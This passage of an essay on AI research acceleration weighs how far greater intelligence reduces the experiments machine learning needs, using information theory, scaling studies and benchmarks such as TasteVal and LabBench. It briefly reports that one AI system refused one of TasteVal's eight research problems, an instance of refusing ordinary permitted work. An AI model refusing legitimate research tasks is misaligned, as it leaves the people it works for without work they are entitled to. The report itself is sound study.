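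Research can also shift to questions that need less compute. One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, uses little compute and is limited more by talent, so a company with abundant labour could produce many more specialised models. Finding better prompts and building better software around a model are similar. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* leaves such shifts out of its calculations, and they are one of Lifland's main reasons for expecting somewhat faster progress than the model predicts. Such shifts bring ρ in the formula closer to zero, because the company adopts whatever methods make the best use of its labour.

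This reply is plausible, but its strength depends on how valuable the cheaper questions are. If a company neglected them because it lacked people, better researchers, or more of them, would gain a lot. But it may have neglected them because the answers add little to a leading model. A separate question is how far a better researcher could reduce the experiments needed for the expensive questions.

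Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. If the researchers differed in ability, the trial could also show whether quality adds labour, multiplies compute or does both. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, doubling an ordinary researcher's compute raises output by 38 percent. For someone ten times better, the increase would be 61 percent if quality adds labour, 20 percent if it multiplies compute and 38 percent if it does both. The increase is largest in the first case because that person is already short of experiments. The differences would be smaller among human researchers, who differ by less than a factor of ten, so the trial would need many participants.

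## Whether greater intelligence reduces the experiments that machine learning needs

Suppose a company wants to know which of 25 datasets will produce the best language model. It could train a full-sized model on each, but that would cost far too much. Researchers already have several ways to get by with less computing power, and a better researcher might use them more skilfully:

- start from a better guess
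- design experiments that answer more than one question
- stop unpromising runs early
- test ideas on small models
- learn more from each result
- predict a result from theory instead of running the experiment.

### How researchers save experiments now

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can show which dataset is best for training a larger one. They trained models of 14 sizes, up to a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on each of 25 datasets. Results from the 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets was better for the billion-parameter models about 80 percent of the time, using about 2 percent of the compute. A company that tried all 25 datasets this way, then trained full-sized models on the three that did best, would use about as much compute as three and a half full-sized models, but it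 might miss the best dataset.

Magnusson and colleagues also learned more from the same models by scoring them differently. The usual score counts correct answers on a multiple-choice test. A model also gives each answer a probability, and the probability of the correct answer can rise well before the model gets more answers right. Using these probabilities, the researchers predicted the better dataset more than 80 percent of the time on several tests, with a ten-thousandth of the full compute.

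Stopping training runs early works for some questions but not others. For choosing datasets, Magnusson and colleagues found that a partly trained model was as good a guide as a smaller, fully trained model that used the same amount of compute. Optimisers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training, are harder to judge early. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven of them and found that which one performs best can change late in training.

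The study by Wen and colleagues also shows how a good guess can reduce the number of experiments needed. Many papers had claimed that a new optimiser was twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Several had run AdamW with settings copied from the GPT-3 model, and changing one of those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. A researcher who suspected the settings at the start could have checked them with a few runs.

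A well-designed experiment can answer two questions with the same runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model recipes and datasets from different years, so each run gave evidence about both. Seven recipes and seven datasets make 49 combinations, but if the effects add up, 13 runs are enough to predict them all. In Patel and Han's results, adding the effects explained 88 percent of the variation. Other changes interact much more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured several improvements separately and calculated that together they should make training 21.7 times as efficient, but the actual gain was 7.9 times.

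Theory can replace some of the most expensive training runs. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to a model's parameters. Its best value usually changes as the model grows, and searching for it directly would take many full-sized runs. A method called μP uses a mathematically derived rule for how the rate should change with the model's width, so researchers can tune a small model and calculate the setting for a large one.

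Good human researchers already use all six methods. An AI system would outperform these researchers only by using the methods better or finding new ones.

### The fewest experiments that could be enough

Information theory limits how much anyone can save. Suppose a model has started to train badly, and exactly one of 1,000 recent code changes is the cause, each equally likely. A yes-or-no result can be relied on to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so n results can distinguish at most 2ⁿ of them. Nine results distinguish 512 and ten distinguish 1,024, so

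minimum number of experiments = log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10

A researcher can reach this minimum by running the code with only the first 500 changes, checking for the fault, and repeating the process on whichever half contains it. Testing the changes one at a time would take about 500 runs on average, so perfect design reduces the number of runs by a factor of about 50. With 100 possible causes the factor would be about 7, and with a million it would be about 25,000.

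These factors compare the ideal researcher with one who has no strategy. Competent programmers already search for faults by halving, so even a far more intelligent programmer could hardly do better. Halving is much harder when searching for improvements. A team with 1,000 ideas, one of them good, could put 500 into a single model, but the bad ones would probably hide the effect of the good one. If the best human needs 40 experiments for such a problem and the minimum is 10, a better researcher can reduce the number by at most a factor of four.

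The minimum number of experiments is lower if each one can have more than two outcomes. Three runs with ten distinguishable outcomes each could separate 1,000 possibilities. A training run produces thousands of measurements, so someone who could interpret them all might need very few runs.

Prior knowledge also lowers the minimum. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average number of yes-or-no results needed is at least

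H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a researcher has good reason to think there is a 90 percent chance that the fault lies in one of ten particular changes. That 90 percent is split evenly among the ten, and the remaining 10 percent is split evenly among the other changes.

| | No prior knowledge | 90 percent chance it is one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum experiments, on average | 10 | 4.5 |
| Testing one at a time, likeliest first | 500 | 55 |
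| Most that better design can save | 50 times | 12 times |

The knowledge makes the one-at-a-time search nine times shorter but only halves the minimum number of experiments. Good guesses and good designs therefore eliminate some of the same experiments. Together they cut the number by a factor of about 110, far less than the 450 expected if their separate factors of 9 and 50 multiplied.

Noise raises the minimum. If each result is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, it provides at most 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits of information. For 1,000 equally likely possibilities, the approximate minimum is then:

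| Chance that a result is wrong | Minimum experiments |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 20% | 36 |
| 30% | 84 |

Random variation between training runs can make it hard to tell which of two datasets is better. When Magnusson and colleagues retrained a billion-parameter model on the same dataset with a different random start, its test scores varied with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. At that level, if one dataset is better by 1 point on average and each is tested with a single run, the worse one will score higher about 36 percent of the time. Picking the better one 95 percent of the time would take about 22 runs on each. A better researcher can't remove this variation by thinking harder, but can reduce the number of runs needed by choosing a measurement that varies less.

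### *That Alien Message*

Researchers may be nowhere near these limits. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to flicker, conveying one bit per second of a video sent by aliens who think far more slowly than people do. The flickering stops after the first frame, which is about four million bits. Physicists and cryptographers spend ten years studying it, and one of their two leading theories is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. The second frame fits that theory, and by the fifth frame they can predict nearly everything they receive.

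Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might favour another theory. He accepts that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but thinks humans have come nowhere near this limit. If a theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, 1,000 bits of the right information could in principle be enough to single it out, and a webcam frame can contain millions of bits.

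The physicist titotal, in *could a superintelligence deduce*, objects that few of those bits carry the right information. After 20 frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the 21st adds little. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes them with billions of times more force. To measure such an attraction, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out air currents. In titotal's view, an AI system could work out the laws of physics much faster than humans did, but it would need the same experiments.

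titotal is right about the webcam, but argues against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, which was only that general relativity would be under consideration. Yudkowsky also agrees that repeated or irrelevant bits teach nothing. The story itself is weak evidence about researcher quality, because most of the world's scientists get ten years to think about each frame. That is an advantage in speed and number as much as in quality.

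An AI company's records are much more useful than a webcam video, because they come from thousands of experiments that people designed to be informative. A better researcher could probably find a lot in them that others had missed. But if nobody at the company has trained a certain kind of model, the records may contain little evidence about how it would behave.

### Taste has to come from experiments

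Researchers also need experiments to develop taste, the sense of which training runs will be informative. They develop it by running experiments and seeing which ones they learn from, though they can pick up some of it from books and colleagues. Taste seems to be largely specific to a field, since scientists who change fields usually need time to get to know the new one before they contribute much. Thinking longer before an experiment helps, but probably less and less until a new result arrives.

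Taste also goes out of date, because experience with last year's models may mislead a researcher about this year's. Suppose a researcher runs 20 experiments a month, each adding one unit of taste, and a tenth of the total goes out of date every month. (The numbers are invented.) Taste then settles at 200 units, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain:

taste = (units learned per experiment × experiments per month) ÷ share lost per month

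If the field moves twice as fast, a fifth of the total goes out of date each month and taste falls from 200 units to 100. To keep it at 200 without more experiments, the researcher has to learn twice as much from each one. A much better researcher would speed up the field and so make their own experience go out of date sooner. A forecast that treats taste as a fixed property of an AI system leaves out this effect.

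AI systems have some ways to learn more without running more experiments. Every copy of a system could learn from every experiment in the company, whereas human researchers learn mainly from their own. A system could also study old research logs and interviews with experts, though the benefit would fade as the field changed. Learning more from each experiment would help most. Machine learning systems have usually needed far more examples than people, but larger models may be closing that gap.

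This is a strong argument that no researcher can do without experiments, but a much weaker one about how many a researcher needs, since it would still hold if a better researcher needed a tenth as many as the best human.

### Improvements that small models don't reveal

Because some improvements mostly help large models, even a well-designed, noise-free trial on a small model can miss them, however often researchers repeat it.

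Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In experiments on small models, they accounted for less than a tenfold gain, or less than a hundredfold when they added improvements measured by others. They attribute most of the rest to two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. In their experiments, a Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimate that even an early Transformer recipe would need 352 times less than an LSTM.

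Developers also changed how they divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended enlarging the model faster than the text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. The two recommendations work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the later one made training 3.7 times more compute-efficient.

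They account for a 3,360-fold gain in total, and these two changes contribute 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. These figures are uncertain because their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so they too had to extrapolate from small models to large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may not recognise such improvements without spending a lot of compute, and that some might even make small models worse. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that is worth 1.1 times the compute in a small training run and 4 times in one that is 100,000 times larger. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, explain why the small gain would be hard to see. A language model's loss, which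 measures how badly it predicts text, falls very slowly as compute (C) grows:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

At that rate, a method worth 1.1 times the compute lowers the loss by only about 0.5 percent, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise or the effect of slightly better settings. A method worth four times the compute would lower it by about 7 percent.

Better analysis can sometimes prevent small experiments from misleading researchers. Wen and colleagues found that the speedup from using Muon and similar optimisers instead of AdamW shrank from 1.4 times in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion. When Qiu and colleagues used theory to adjust the settings, the speedup stayed close to 1.4 times from 0.19 to 1.4 billion parameters, but it quickly disappeared when the adjustment was wrong. The error in the 2020 advice about model size was also avoidable,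 since Kaplan's team had left some parameters out of their count and used an unsuitable setting for the start of training. A better researcher might have drawn the right conclusion from the same small models.

The Transformer's growing advantage was also visible in small models, by comparing how fast the two types of model improved with compute. But such trends are hard to measure. Magnusson and colleagues tested eight ways of extrapolating from several small model sizes, and none chose datasets better than ranking them by their results at one small size, for the same compute.

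The reliability of small trials also depends on the question and on how much larger the final training run will be. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports almost the same ranking of optimisers at 124 million and 210 million parameters, but the second size is less than twice the first. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares optimisers for models that receive further training on mathematics. Muon does better if the original training used up to 2.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and AdamW does better beyond that. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so a researcher relying on a trial below that threshold would have chosen the wrong optimiser.

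Some problems appear only in larger models. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has addressed such problems, including unstable training and a lack of memory. In their small-scale tests, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better model designs 3.7, but they think the designs mattered mainly because they made much larger models possible. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well. Small trials could therefore understate the value of research on model design and overstate the value of research on data.

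In a software intelligence explosion, computing hardware would stay fixed, so larger training runs couldn't make a new method more valuable. Davidson thinks this makes an explosion less likely, but probably only slightly, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and compute grows only a little in that time. In his hypothetical example, a year's new methods are worth about as much as having 3 times the compute when used in the new, larger model, and 2.5 times when used at the previous year's scale.

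Fixed hardware would also make prediction easier in one respect. Today, the largest training runs keep growing, so researchers have to predict results at sizes nobody has tried. If the largest runs stayed the same size, researchers could compare each result with what they had predicted from trials a hundredth as large, and a better researcher could learn from the errors.

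## What tests of AI systems' research judgement have found

Forecasters long had to rely on expert opinion to estimate how much more a better researcher gets from the same experiments. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research measured this in *TasteVal* by giving AI systems and human experts the same problems and the same chip, then comparing how much computing time each needed to reach a given result.

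### Eight problems and forty hours

The test consists of eight machine learning problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that no AI system can learn the answers. They published one example that isn't in the test. In it, the researcher gets about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, including 1.47 billion in Chinese but only 12 million in Zulu, and chooses 500 million to train a small language model on. The score is how well that model predicts good text, and every language counts equally.

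To separate taste from implementation, the human or AI system taking the test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code without making any research decisions. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, which runs one experiment at a time, and may last up to 120 hours overall. Time spent thinking does not count towards the 40 hours.

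The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each AI system made six attempts per problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare two researchers by how many hours each takes to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a score that an AI system reaches in 20, the system's compute multiplier is 2. They also rescale final scores so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert's solution gets 1.

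| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95 percent interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each problem | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
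| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts, and its interval is wide. A system's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude from one problem to another, so the average depends heavily on which eight problems are in the test. The human attempts also varied a lot. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, but comparing everyone on the other seven hardly changes its multiplier, which is then 2.25. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert.

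The AI systems led despite a weakness in basic experimental practice. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

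### How a 14 percent lead becomes a 2.3-fold one

Opus 5.5 finished with a score only 14 percent above the best expert's, yet needed less than half the computing time to match that expert. Both can be true because progress on a problem usually slows down. Suppose the expert's score rises by the same amount, b, every time the computing time doubles, and reaches 1 after 40 hours. After t hours,

expert's score = 1 + b × log₂(t/40)

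If an AI system's score is always higher than the expert's by d, it reaches 1 sooner, and

compute multiplier = 2^(d/b)

With b = 0.12, the expert scores 0.76 after 10 hours, 0.88 after 20 and 1 after 40. A system that always scores 0.14 higher reaches 1 after about 18 hours, so its multiplier is 2.2, close to the 2.3 measured for Opus 5.5. The same calculation gives values of b from about 0.12 to 0.30 for most of the other systems in the table. It fails for Opus 4.8 because that system's average score is slightly above the expert's but its average multiplier is below 1. Averages over eight very different problems can't be expected to fit one curve closely.

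The next table shows the compute multiplier for a given lead in score, depending on how much the expert gains from each doubling of computing time.

| Lead in score | Expert gains 0.06 per doubling | Expert gains 0.12 | Expert gains 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.12 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.24 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.48 | 256 | 16 | 4 |

The multiplier therefore depends on the problem as much as on the researcher. When the expert has almost stopped improving, a tiny lead in score corresponds to a very large amount of compute, which may be one reason the multipliers differ so much between problems.

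The compute multiplier of the best AI systems has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), after doubling every 14.0 months before that. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. It would help explain the difference if each rise of 0.15 in the score doubles the compute multiplier. At the scores' steady growth rate, a score of 0.25 takes about ten months to rise by 0.15, while a score of 1 takes about three. The multiplier's doubling time would therefore fall from about ten months to three even though the scores' growth rate stayed the same.

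Much of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from the conversion between score and compute. This explanation is incomplete, because the conversion would produce a gradual change and Jaffe and Sherburn found a sharp one at the release of GPT-5.2. With so few leading systems to plot, though, the two might be hard to tell apart.

The right measure of Opus 5.5's lead depends on what a company wants. If it needs a fixed result on each of many problems, Opus 5.5 could finish 2.3 times as many on the same chip. The 14 percent figure applies if the company gives one problem the full 40 hours and wants the best possible result. Returns that look proportional when measured in compute can therefore be much smaller when measured by the quality of the result. They also become harder to sustain, since each doubling of the multiplier requires another fixed gain in score. If Opus 5.5's multiplier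 doubled every three months for another year, it would rise from 2.3 to about 37, which would require a score of roughly 1.6 if the learning curve kept its shape.

### Putting the trend into forecasts

The AI Futures Model treats taste as a multiplier on what researchers get from experiments, so the compute multiplier can be used directly in the model. Jaffe and Sherburn used Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 and measured general AI progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025, while Kokotajlo's settings imply that taste doubles about every 8 points.

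| Model output | Kokotajlo's settings | With the *TasteVal* trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that better taste alone sustains an explosion | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues and that untested parts of taste, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. It also assumes that the rate would be the same at a leading AI company, where experiments use far more than one chip. This last assumption is doubtful because the multiplier depends on how flat the expert's learning curve has become, and curves for large projects may be flatter or steeper than those for 40 hours on one H100.

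They also tried the trend in an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, AI systems that direct all experiments can sustain faster progress by themselves if a parameter for the return to researcher quality exceeds about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, faster progress would sustain itself only if the parameter were in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

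### Is this taste or optimisation?

A researcher can do well on these problems by skilfully adjusting known methods, which is not what most people mean by great taste. To find out how much originality the test involved, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the solutions that AI researchers submitted. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined published methods, and some changed the structure of a published method. The classifier found no component new to the literature in any of them, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

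The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined published methods and 8 percent modified a published method. So the objection is right about what the test covers, but it doesn't show that the experts displayed an ability the AI systems lacked. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent a useful method. *TasteVal* provides good evidence about designing and interpreting experiments, but almost none about finding the rare idea that could be worth ten times the compute.

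The problems are also unusual in that every solution gets a quick and reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four problems, so the AI systems had to build their own measures of progress. The multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older system, Opus 4.5, fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also puts the AI systems at a disadvantage, since the experts could see their scores. Still, frontier researchers often have to invent their own measures, so the 2.3 probably overstates the lead Opus 5.5 would have in frontier research.

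Skill at predicting results has grown more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI systems to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that other researchers had proposed. Even the best possible predictor would make errors, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. AI systems have closed about half the gap between that unavoidable error and the error from guessing that the next score will equal the last one. On the present trend, they would not close 90 percent of it until late 2030. A researcher who could predict results that well would still have to run the experiments that matter most, because their outcomes are uncertain.

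### Judging research when there is no quick score

Choosing which project to start is harder to test, since the result may take years to appear. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that researchers held strongly after discussion. It reached 77 percent for the final 92 pairs of proposals, whose scores differed by at least two points.

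The best AI system, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and most were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, AI systems seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal addressed it.

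This test could show that an AI system has worse judgement than experts, but it could hardly show that one has better judgement. If every pair has a right answer, and the official label and a second expert's opinion are each right with probability p, independently, then they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 77 percent when p is about 87 percent. A judge who was never wrong would score 87 percent, only ten points above a human expert, because the other 13 percent of labels would be wrong. The official labels may be more reliable than this because they come from researchers who were confident, and a perfect judge would then score higher.

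Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six AI systems the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and checked how many of them matched papers that people published in 2026. For comparison, they measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The AI systems reached 18 percent of that level for ideas and 26 percent for the literature they cited. The systems identified the problems that people worked on much more often than the approaches people took.

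These six were small, cheap or openly available systems, so the results are weak evidence of how well the leading ones would do. Matching human papers was also a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched more ideas than any of the others, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of scoring because it rewards recovering the one path that researchers happened to take. They instead require each proposal to state in advance what result would prove it wrong. This method ranked four leading AI systems consistently, but the study did not compare them with humans.

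An idea that nobody published could be bad or brilliant, so Zhong and colleagues also had eleven reviewers rate 192 papers and proposals without telling them which were AI-written. On a scale of 0 to 100 for expected success, the reviewers gave human papers 71 and AI proposals 50. AI proposals that matched no human paper scored 47, against 54 for the others, which suggests that the unmatched ideas were mostly weak, not overlooked. But the reviewers recognised 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their ratings.

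### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested five AI systems on 20 decisions that a biology laboratory had faced. They gave each system the records the laboratory had at the time and graded its advice on criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 percent of the criteria. Across the five systems, the pass rate was 47 percent for identifying what something was but only 21 percent for choosing or ranking options. For designing experiments, the best system's pass rate was 9 percent.

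Yet a one-sentence hint could correct some of these decisions. In one case, four of the five systems designed the test that the laboratory preferred but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate, its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. Similar hints reversed all five wrong decisions on which they were tried, though each was run only once. GPT-6 Astra seems to have had the relevant knowledge but not used it. If so, a modest improvement in judgement could produce a much larger gain in output, as Shockley's formula predicts when one factor lags behind the others.

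*LabBench* comes from a company that sells this kind of data. It includes no human scores, so it doesn't show whether other biologists given the same records would also have disagreed with the laboratory. The laboratory's own choice may not have been the best one.

A test of study design in political science gave a different result. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 AI systems to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI systems then compared the proposals with summaries of highly cited papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder, without knowing who had written what. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 percent of the time, but almost all the leading systems released in 2026 beat his more often than not. Most of those 2026 systems still did worse than Snyder on whether the question was worth answering.

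Snyder's designs were at some disadvantage. He published many of the papers decades ago, before some modern methods were common, and he had to carry out his studies with data that existed. An AI system only had to describe a study, so its design could look good even if the data it needed didn't exist.

Another reason the results for questions are uncertain is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that AI systems may not yet have learned what makes a question important, or that people may value a question partly because a human chose it. The second explanation would be a serious problem for measuring superhuman taste, because there would be no shared standard to exceed. It seems less likely in machine learning, where a good choice of problem can eventually lead to a cheaper or more capable model.

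In *IdeaTaste*, AI systems scored higher on problems than on approaches, which seems to show the opposite weakness. But the scores measure whether a system picked the same problem as someone else, not whether the problem was important. Human papers also matched one another far more often on problems than on approaches, because an approach is more specific. The two studies also tested different AI systems, so their results don't really contradict each other.

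### Research tasks that people assign

Most research work inside AI companies still begins with a person choosing the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's November estimates of how often its AI systems finish such tasks without help.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
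| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. These figures show that AI systems are quickly taking over implementation, but they measure the share of assigned tasks a system completes, not how much better its research is than a person's.

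METR's tests show a similar divide. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task leading AI systems can complete, measured by how long people need, doubled every four months in METR's original tests, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially in the new ones. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

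An AI system that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily a better researcher. A person who can do a week of ordinary work unaided may have no better ideas than one who can do only a day's. But METR's results on evaluation design are more relevant than most, because designing evaluations is part of AI research and METR's staff would have used a good design.

### How far above the best human?

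*TasteVal* is the only one of these tests in which an AI system clearly outperformed human experts at choosing and interpreting machine learning experiments. With 24 experts and eight problems, its human baseline is on average the best of three people, which is below the human maximum. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of three is about 0.85 SDs above the median, while the best of a thousand is 3.1 SDs above it. On the December 2025 curve of the AI Futures Model, the best of a thousand would get about 2.6 times as much from the same compute as the best of three. By this rough calculation, Opus 5.5, at 2.3 times the baseline, would be slightly below the best human researcher, but the interval around its score runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it could be well below or well above.

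The calculation may be unfair to Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn compared its average over six attempts at each problem with the best human attempt. Those best attempts could come from different experts, so no one person would necessarily do as well on all eight problems.

However, some of Opus 5.0's lead may come from thinking speed, which is separate from quality. When Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking between experiments, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished, its estimated compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. No human researcher could write 200,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, while waiting for a training run. An AI system held to human speed, like the one in the opening case, would lose this advantage.

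No test has yet shown an AI system choosing research problems or directions better than the best humans. Most of the tests could not detect such a system because they score AI systems against human choices or opinions. A better test would carry out the projects that humans and AI systems each choose and compare the results. *TasteVal* does this for single experiments in 40 hours on one chip, but testing a research direction this way could take months and thousands of chips.

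## The argument that intelligence is not what holds science back

However good a researcher's judgement is, an experiment that takes six months still takes six months. Some critics of the intelligence explosion have built a general argument on this:

1. Science needs data, instruments, time, money and permission as well as thought.
2. Those other inputs are already scarcer than thought.
3. When one input is scarce, more of a plentiful one achieves little.
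4. So greater intelligence would add little to science.

Few people deny that science needs more than thought, but whether thought is more plentiful than the other inputs depends on the problem. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests drawing a pie chart of what slows progress on each problem, and thinks that in many cases intelligence isn't the main obstacle. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that a more intelligent researcher would need as much data, time and money as anyone else to get the same result.

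### Where critics think the bottleneck lies

The writer Kevin Kelly argues that science is held back by the time experiments take. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough thinking can solve any problem. *Thinkism*, published in The Technium, responds to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI learns to design proteins within hours, orders some from laboratories, and has advanced nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly expects that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading every paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data and living cells can't be hurried. In his view, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than real cells, but someone still has to check them against real cells.

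Kelly agrees that AI would speed up science. He argues against the idea that it would bring instant results, so his essay is good evidence against a transformation in a week but little evidence about what a better researcher would achieve in ten years.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes a more radical claim in a 2017 essay, which MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes at length. He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a civilisation as well as a brain, so improving only the brain would achieve little. As evidence, he points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't go on to solve the major outstanding problems. According to Noah Smith in Noahpinion, Chollet added in 2026 that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and that increasing it is like making a ball rounder, not a tower taller.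 This is a separate reason for pessimism, since better minds would then add little even with unlimited data and instruments.

Yudkowsky, who wrote the reply, accepts that every mind needs some experience, but objects that it may not need much, or much time to get it. In three days, AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go far better than any human, though Go gives perfect feedback and most sciences don't. He also asks why the same argument doesn't prove that humans can't achieve much more than chimpanzees, who live in an environment too. He guesses that AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster, whereas computers a thousand times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. If he is right, AI research in 2017 was limited much more by thinking than by computing power. But both figures are guesses, and neither measures the effect of better thinking.

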